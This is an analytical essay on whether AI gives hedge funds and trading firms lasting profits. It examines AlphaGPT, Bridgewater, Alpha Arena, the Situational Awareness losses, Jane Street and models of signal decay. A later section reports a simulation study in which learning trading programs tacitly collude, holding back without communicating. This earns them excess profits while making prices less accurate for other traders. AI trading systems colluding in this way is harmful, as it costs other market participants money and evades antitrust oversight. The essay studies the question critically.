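Faster research makes this review more important. Suppose a team tests 100 ideas a year, 10 of which are real, and its backtest passes 80% of real signals and 5% of false ones. The committee sees 8 real signals and 4 or 5 false ones. An agent then tests 10,000 less carefully chosen ideas, of which only 1% are real. Now the committee sees 80 real signals and 495 false ones. The firm has ten times as many good signals, but it can profit from them only if someone can tell them from the false ones.

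An agent could replace that skill by proposing better ideas or by judging them better. If 10% of its 10,000 ideas were real, 64% of those that passed the backtest would be real, the same proportion as for the human team. Man Group has not published a comparison of how AlphaGPT's signals and those of the firm's researchers have performed. That comparison would be the best evidence of whether the system has the researchers' skill, and the firm should be able to make it, since it tracks each signal's live returns against its backtest.

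Bridgewater Associates, the macro hedge fund firm, has the more ambitious goal. Its research lab is building an "artificial investor" meant to match or exceed experts in everything investors do, according to Bridgewater's *AIA Labs*. Its staff use something closer to an assistant day to day. In a May 2026 talk, Bridgewater (2026) described PAT, an automated analyst that does hours of exploratory research in minutes and learns from investors' feedback.

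Another Bridgewater experiment bears on whether a fund can buy skill. The firm trained a model on its own investors' judgments about which information mattered, then tested it on six information-filtering tasks. The model was more accurate than every leading general-purpose model in the test and cost a fraction as much to run. However, Bridgewater ran the test itself, and picking out useful information is not the same as predicting a price.

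If the result holds up, a rival could not get the same judgment by subscribing to the same general model, but Bridgewater could keep using that judgment after the investors who supplied it had left. Teece would call this codifying tacit knowledge. Skill would still give the firm an advantage, but as a private asset that needs fewer skilled people to run.

### Models that trade alone

Bridgewater's machine learning fund gained 11% in 2025, against 34% for its flagship, but the flagship probably took more risk. Institutional Investor calls the two products AIA Labs 15 and Pure Alpha 18 Percent, and the numbers in such names are usually volatility targets. Scaled down to the same risk, the flagship would have gained about 28%. If the two funds' returns were independent, the remaining gap of 17 points would have a t-statistic of only about 0.8 after one year.

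Public contests give models more freedom but last even less time. The company Nof1 ran one called Alpha Arena for 17 days in October and November 2025. Six language models each traded cryptocurrency futures with $10,000 of real money. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won with a gain of about 22%, and DeepSeek's model gained about 5%. The models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI lost about 30% to 63%.

Luck could easily explain the winning result. If each account had a volatility of 100% a year, which is not unusual for leveraged cryptocurrency bets, the best of six traders with no skill would be expected to gain about 27% in 17 days. The average account lost about 28%, so the contest was not evidence that models in general could trade well either. Newer models have since replaced all six, and a contest this short could establish that a new one was skilled only if its Sharpe ratio was above 9.

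The Spanish test lasted much longer but used no real money. Its plain question came closest to letting models invest on their own, but the resulting portfolios did not beat the index by a statistically significant amount. So far there is much better evidence that AI can do parts of a researcher's job than that it can run a fund.

### Forecasting events and beating prices

AI's results in forecasting contests are more impressive. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines (AFP, October 2026). The best bots also tied with professional forecasters that summer, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026).

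These contests test judgment about uncertain events, which people might have expected to remain a human skill. But good forecasts are not enough to make money in a market. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a central bank cuts interest rates and costs 70 cents. Before trading costs, the expected profit from buying it is

$$\text{expected profit} = \text{true probability} - \text{price}$$

A forecasting contest rewards accuracy even when it comes from information everyone already has. A bot could therefore score well by copying prices from betting markets, but it could never profit by trading against them. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens trades at 70 cents. If the true probability is 70%, a bot that forecasts 70% will do well in the contest but earn nothing on average by trading. A trader would earn an average of 5 cents per contract by knowing that the probability was 75% instead,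 even if the trader's other forecasts were poor.

Profiting from a correct forecast is harder with stocks because their prices reflect what investors expect over many years. Someone who correctly predicts that a company's profits will double can still lose money if other investors expected them to triple. As more funds use the same bots, prices will also reflect the bots' forecasts, so a trader will need information that those forecasts don't include. The contest results still make it more plausible that AI could do a skilled investor's work, especially in macro trading, where funds often bet on events. Showing that it can would require having the bots trade at real prices.

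### A 65% loss that says little about AI's skill

The hedge fund Situational Awareness might look like a test of AI as an investor. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it to invest in companies that stood to gain from advances in AI. *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude* (Duprey, 2026) reports that the fund lost 65% of its value in one quarter and spends $18 million a year on Anthropic's Claude to help pick stocks, down from $23 million in late October.

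Situational Awareness lost 65% after fees from July through September 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) relies on the Wall Street Journal, which reviewed the fund's letter to investors. The fund had been up 439% through June, according to an investor letter cited in SpotGamma's *Anatomy of a Margin Call* (2026). These figures are consistent because a dollar invested in January would have grown to $5.39 by the end of June, and a 65% loss would have left $1.89.

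*Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that nearly all the fund's losses came in July, when it lost 67%. By Duprey's account, three companies linked to AI infrastructure made up three-quarters of its stock portfolio, and its leverage reportedly reached 4 to 1. At that leverage, a fall of about 17% in the portfolio wipes out 67% of the fund's capital. *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉* (张), on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, reports that the software shares the fund had shorted rose while its AI shares fell. Its short positions therefore added to the losses instead of offsetting them.

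Banks demanded more collateral from Situational Awareness, and the fund sold shares to raise it, which pushed prices down further. Citadel, a much larger hedge fund firm, then bought most of the fund's public portfolio at more than 10% below market value, according to Fortune (2026). Leverage had also forced Long-Term Capital Management, and many quantitative funds in August 2007, to sell at the worst time. Situational Awareness has since stopped borrowing.

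None of this measures how well Claude picks stocks. Aschenbrenner had argued for investing in AI infrastructure in a 2024 essay, and he used leverage to enlarge the bet. A fund that made the same bet with the same leverage and no AI tools would have lost about as much. Weak company results don't explain the loss either. By Duprey's figures, revenue at the computing company Nebius rose 571% and profit at the chipmaker SK Hynix rose 632%, but their shares fell by about 27% to 51% in a month.

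The 439% gain in the first half of the year is equally poor evidence that AI made the fund skilled, because leveraged AI shares would have risen sharply without Claude. To measure Claude's contribution, the fund would have to record the model's recommendations before trading, then compare them over several years with its staff's own choices among similar companies, at the same leverage.

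## Whether AI profits will spread or stay with a few firms

An AI agent that can do a skilled researcher's work makes that skill less scarce only if many firms can use the agent. Earlier tools took years to spread, but a developer can sell a new model to every fund on the day of its release. Alpha from AI might therefore disappear much faster than alpha from earlier tools did. Alternatively, a few firms might keep most of the alpha from AI because they own the data, computers and capital that the models require. Either outcome would cast doubt on the fourth premise, that AI resembles earlier tools.

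### When every fund buys the same model

*Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary from the University of Texas's McCombs School of Business, warns that funds will converge on the same positions if dozens of them build on the same two or three models and analyze the same earnings releases. It cites research that Lopez-Lira, who ran the GPT-4 headline test, presented to European regulators in June 2025.

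Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, turn this worry into a formula for a signal's half-life, the time it takes to lose half of its excess return:

$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{\theta + \delta}, \qquad \delta = \frac{N\phi\rho a}{\lambda}$$

$\theta$ is the rate at which the signal would fade without AI, and $\delta$ is the extra decay that AI trading causes. $N$ is the number of institutions, $\phi$ is the share of them that use AI to make forecasts, and $a$ is how aggressively they trade. $\rho$ measures how alike their AI systems are, from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is how far an order moves the price.

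Without AI, a signal's return decays at a rate $\theta$ of 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of 58 months. Meng and Chen put today's $\phi$ at about 0.7 and $\rho$ at about 0.6, and report a half-life of 18 months. At that rate, a signal would keep 40% of its return after two years, compared with 75% without AI.

In the model, firms also retrain their AI on recent prices, which earlier AI trades have corrected, so the signal looks weaker in the new data. At an 18-month half-life, retrained AI would find only about 31% of the signal's original effect. The model also includes firms' fear of falling behind, which keeps them spending on AI even when the spending is no longer profitable.

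Meng and Chen conclude that AI investment then earns no net alpha in total. But firms in their model have different costs, and only the last firm to adopt AI breaks even, so firms with lower costs should still make a profit. The formula for $\delta$ is also odd, because dividing by $\lambda$ makes a signal decay more slowly when each order moves the price further. The general point holds despite both problems, since more traders with similar forecasts should use up a signal sooner.

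### The model against measured returns

The 18-month figure depends heavily on its inputs. The AI share of 0.7 seems high, because it is supposed to count only institutions that use AI to produce forecasts. In AIMA's 2025 survey, half the managers did not use generative AI in investment decisions, though some may use older machine learning.

The similarity of 0.6 looks even less realistic. In the model, it gives two AI systems' forecasting errors a correlation of 0.6², or 0.36, if the shared and private parts of the errors are equally large. Funds that traded on such forecasts in the same markets should have clearly related returns. Yet Chen and colleagues measured an average correlation of only 0.021 between AI-driven funds, lower than between other funds. A $\rho$ of 0.15 would fit that figure better. If nothing else changed, it would cut $\delta$ to a quarter and lengthen the half-life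 to about 37 months.

The measured correlation mostly describes macro funds before language models became common. It is also an average over many years, so it can't show whether AI funds' returns become more alike as adoption rises, as the model predicts. Meng and Chen report that the monthly spread between AI funds' returns fell from 4.1% to 2.9%, and that institutions' portfolios became 42% more similar. Both results come from simulated funds and portfolios, so they illustrate the prediction but don't test it.

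Even a small rise in the correlation between strategies would sharply increase risk for firms that combine many of them and borrow heavily. A-Team Insight describes an industry panel that had no answer when asked whether strategies built on similar models would remain independent enough to support leverage of five to seven times. Suppose a firm runs 100 strategies, each with a volatility of 10% a year. If they are independent, the combined volatility is 1%, or 6% with leverage of six times. If their average correlation rises to 0.05, the leveraged volatility is almost 15%. Returning to 6% would require cutting leverage to about 2.5 times, which would reduce the firm's profit by more than half even if none of its signals had weakened.

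### What Jane Street's revenue consists of

The case for concentration begins with Jane Street, a trading firm founded in 2000. It earned $39.6 billion in trading revenue in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). With only 3,500 employees, it earned 11% more than its nearest rival, the bank JPMorgan. Hedgeweek's *Jane Street outpaces rivals with record $40bn trading haul* puts two other large trading firms, Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading, at about $12 billion each. Non-bank trading firms together earned $114 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026). If these figures are comparable, the three firms earned more than half of that total.

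Jane Street is also buying computing power on a scale that few rivals could match. In April 2026 it committed about $6 billion to rent computing from CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, and bought $1 billion of its shares, according to CoreWeave (2026). Jane Street said it was training large models on "massive volumes of noisy data." The computing agreement is worth about 15% of the firm's 2025 revenue. The agreement expanded an existing relationship, so Jane Street was already using some AI computing, but a deal this large may be as much a result of the firm's success as a cause of it.

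Jane Street is a market maker, so some of its revenue is payment for standing ready to buy and sell rather than alpha. In practice, that payment is hard to separate from the reward for good forecasts. Suppose a market maker earns 1 cent a share on the 90% of its trades with ordinary investors and loses 5 cents a share on the 10% with better-informed traders. Its average profit is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 cents a share. If a machine learning model helps it avoid half of its trades with informed traders, its profit rises to 0.65 cents per share of its original volume. The spread hasn't changed, so the extra profit comes from forecasting, but the firm would still report it as market-making income.

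Some of the revenue came from stakes in AI companies. Private investments, mostly a stake in Anthropic, added about $830 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025). Anirban Sen of Reuters reported that such stakes also helped in the first quarter of 2026, along with computer-driven trades lasting from several minutes to days. Those trades are a more likely source of alpha from machine learning than the stakes are, but Sen didn't report how much they earned.

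Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July 2026, its first losing month in about a decade (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*, 2026). Part of the loss came from its investment in Situational Awareness and from bets on Asian shares. In an internal memo, the firm attributed much of the loss to trades that had done very well in the second quarter, according to 华尔街见闻's *“AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！* Its debt documents reportedly show that it has moved toward longer-term bets like those of a hedge fund (金融界, *华尔街顶级做市商为何踩中AI投资巨雷？*, 2026).

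Ordinary market making would be very unlikely to lose that much in a month, so a good part of the record revenue probably came from risky positions, including some that rose simply because AI shares did. But those positions can't explain all of it. By mid-August the firm had still earned over $40 billion for the year, and one of its partners wrote that its short-term trading "seems more profitable than ever." Jane Street does not publish returns for each strategy, so outsiders cannot calculate its alpha.

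Jane Street paid its employees $9.38 billion in 2025, an average of $2.68 million each, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street's Pay Pool More Than Doubled to $9.4 Billion in 2025* (2026). That is nearly a quarter of its revenue. Scarce staff evidently still command a large share of the profit, even though the firm spends billions on machines.

### Whether AI has lowered the barrier to entry

Someone with a subscription to a language model can now write and backtest a trading strategy in minutes, work that used to require programming skills and months of preparation. Robot Wealth (2026), a blog for traders, accepts that these barriers are falling quickly but argues that the result is mostly more false discoveries. Man Group's investment committee would face the same problem if it received many machine-made signals, but a newcomer has no committee to review them.

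Large firms, meanwhile, are building AI tools that newcomers can't rent. Hedgeweek reports the view that the industry is dividing between firms that can build their own language models and firms that can't, because "anyone can use Claude." It estimates that a research lab at Millennium, one of the largest hedge fund firms, will cost about $100 million a year. That is 0.2% of assets for a firm managing $50 billion, but a $1 billion fund would have to earn an extra 10% a year to pay for it. George Kailias, founder of the AI-based hedge fund Aethon, told Hedgeweek that the costs aren't worth it for small platforms.

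The case for profits spreading is that established firms are slow to change. *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* points out that discretionary funds, despite employing few technical staff, adopted alternative data faster than quantitative funds did. Quantitative funds wanted long, clean histories covering many companies, and the new data did not fit their systems. Discretionary funds ignored those problems and found simpler ways to use the data. Newcomers might do the same with AI agents.

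That precedent is a good reason to expect some newcomers to succeed, but weak evidence that profits will spread widely. The discretionary funds that adopted the data already had clients and experienced investors. The gains from ChatGPT also went mainly to large, old hedge fund firms. AI seems to have lowered the cost of producing a strategy much more than the cost of producing one that rivals don't have.

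High-Flyer, the Chinese quantitative firm, shows how both outcomes can happen at once. It bought thousands of AI chips for its own research before its founder started DeepSeek in 2023. DeepSeek lets anyone download its language models, so a rival fund can use them without paying High-Flyer, but High-Flyer keeps its trading models and data private.

High-Flyer's funds gained 56.6% in 2025, but the returns can't show that DeepSeek was responsible. The funds beat the average Chinese quantitative fund by about 26 percentage points. If the difference in returns has a volatility of 15% a year, the t-statistic is only about 1.7, and even that overstates the evidence because High-Flyer attracted attention partly for its high returns. A model that is good at conversation also may not be good at predicting share prices.

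### Traders that learn to hold back

Profits could persist even if all firms had the same tool and no secrets, as long as they learned to compete less. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether trading programs could learn to do this in a simulated market.

A simplified example shows what they stand to gain. Two traders know that a share is worth $10 more than its price. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

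| | First trader buys | Second trader buys | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3,333 | 3,333 | $11,111 | $11,111 |
| Both hold back | 2,500 | 2,500 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Only the second holds back | 3,750 | 2,500 | $14,063 | $9,375 |

Both traders earn more if they both hold back, but either can earn even more for one round by buying extra shares while the other holds back. People usually need to communicate to sustain such an arrangement. The programs in the simulation couldn't communicate and didn't know whom they were trading against.

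They used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value, $Q$, for every action in every situation. After each trade it updates one entry:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-w)\,Q_{\text{old}} + w\,\big(\text{profit} + d \times \text{best } Q \text{ in the next situation}\big)$$

Here $w$ is the weight on the latest result and $d$ is how much future profits count. A situation consists of the asset's current value, plus its value and price in the previous period. The program usually picks the action with the highest $Q$, but sometimes tries one at random. It does this less often over time.

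Dou and colleagues found that the programs ended up with profits above the competitive level, by two different routes.

The first works through prices. Early on, aggressive trading looks best, so all the programs trade aggressively and prices move sharply toward the asset's value. Occasional experiments then show that holding back earns more after a period of moderate price moves. Once all the programs hold back after such periods, prices keep moving moderately, so the programs continue to hold back. After a sharp price move, they return to aggressive trading. This response acts like a punishment for any program that stops holding back, although nobody programmed it.

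The price can play this role only if it shows how hard the programs traded. That requires other traders to place few random orders and many investors to pay little attention to news about the asset's value.

The second route is a learning error, which appears when random orders are common. Suppose aggressive trading earns $11 on average and cautious trading earns $10. With $w$ at 0.1 and future profits left out, one unlucky loss of $40 lowers the estimate for aggressive trading from $11 to $5.90. The program switches to cautious trading and rarely tries aggressive trading again, so the estimate stays low. A lucky gain of $60 would raise the estimate to $15.90, but the program would then keep trading aggressively, and the results would soon bring the estimate back down. Because only the underestimates last, each program becomes too cautious, and together the programs earn more as a result.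 Dou and colleagues call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity."

Both routes made prices less accurate and trading harder for everyone else, and both worked better with fewer programs. Meng and Chen cite this research as evidence that similar AI systems reduce one another's returns, but the opposite happened in the simulation. Similar traders use up a signal when they trade on it as hard as they can, so holding back preserves it.

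### Whether real markets resemble the simulation

The columnist Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the researchers say there was none. He is right about the ordinary meaning, and it matters legally because, according to Dou and colleagues, antitrust enforcers currently look for communication or shared intent and so would largely miss this behavior. But other traders would lose the same amount of money whether or not the behavior is called collusion.

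A more serious doubt is whether the programs would behave the same way outside the simulation. There, they receive the exact value of each asset and can train for as long as they need in a market whose rules never change. Real firms have noisy forecasts and a short history to train on. Their staff could also notice that a program was trading too cautiously and adjust it to trade more, which would undo the second route.

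New competitors could also reduce profits. In the example with two traders, a third who bought 2,500 shares would cut the first two traders' profits from $12,500 to $6,250 each. The number of programs in each simulation is fixed, so no newcomer can take advantage of the others' restraint.

In some real markets, only a few important competitors meet constantly, as in the races on the London Stock Exchange, which six firms dominated. Learning programs have also started to appear in trading, and US regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type that uses one. The simulation makes it plausible that profits could last in such a market, but Dou and colleagues' evidence that algorithms learn to hold back comes entirely from simulations.

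### What the sellers of AI could keep

Companies that sell AI to funds might take much of the profit, as the sellers of fast connections did in the speed race example. Axios' *Anthropic deepens its ties to Wall Street* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched ten agents for common financial tasks in May and was expanding its partnerships with the biggest banks.

Hedge funds are customers too. Anthropic is working with Millennium on a "digital risk analyst" that studies the firm's positions under its risk managers' supervision. Millennium says the project will draw on its new internal AI lab. Man Group's agreement is more directly about returns. It includes using Claude to help portfolio teams generate alpha, according to Hedgeweek's *Man Group partners with Anthropic to embed AI across investment processes*.

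An AI developer's share of the profit depends on how many funds it sells to and how good its rivals' models are. In the earlier model of signal decay, five firms sharing a signal together earned little more than half of what a single owner did, so someone selling only that signal could charge the most by selling it to one fund. A general language model has millions of other users, so its developer has good reason to sell it widely, and competition from similar models limits the price. Funds would then keep whatever they earned by combining the language model with their own data.

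Jane Street profits from AI both by trading with its own models and by holding stakes in Anthropic and CoreWeave, which gain value when other firms spend more on AI.

A developer could also trade for itself, using a model it had not released. This is conjecture, but the incentives are fairly clear, because the developer would have a tool that nobody else could buy. The fastest trading firms got rich from the same kind of relative advantage. The developer would still need market data, lenders and cheap trading, but it could get those by hiring a team or partnering with a fund.

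The advantage might last only until a rival's model caught up. If that took six months, returns would need an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 2.8 to reach a t-statistic of 2, so outsiders might never be sure the advantage had existed.

The developer would also risk its other business. Funds reveal what they are researching when they use a model, and many would probably leave if they suspected that its developer was trading against them. Trading would have to earn more than those customers paid. With a very good model, it could, since a fund like Medallion can earn billions of dollars a year. Funds that bought the model after its release would then be late users, however quickly they adopted it.
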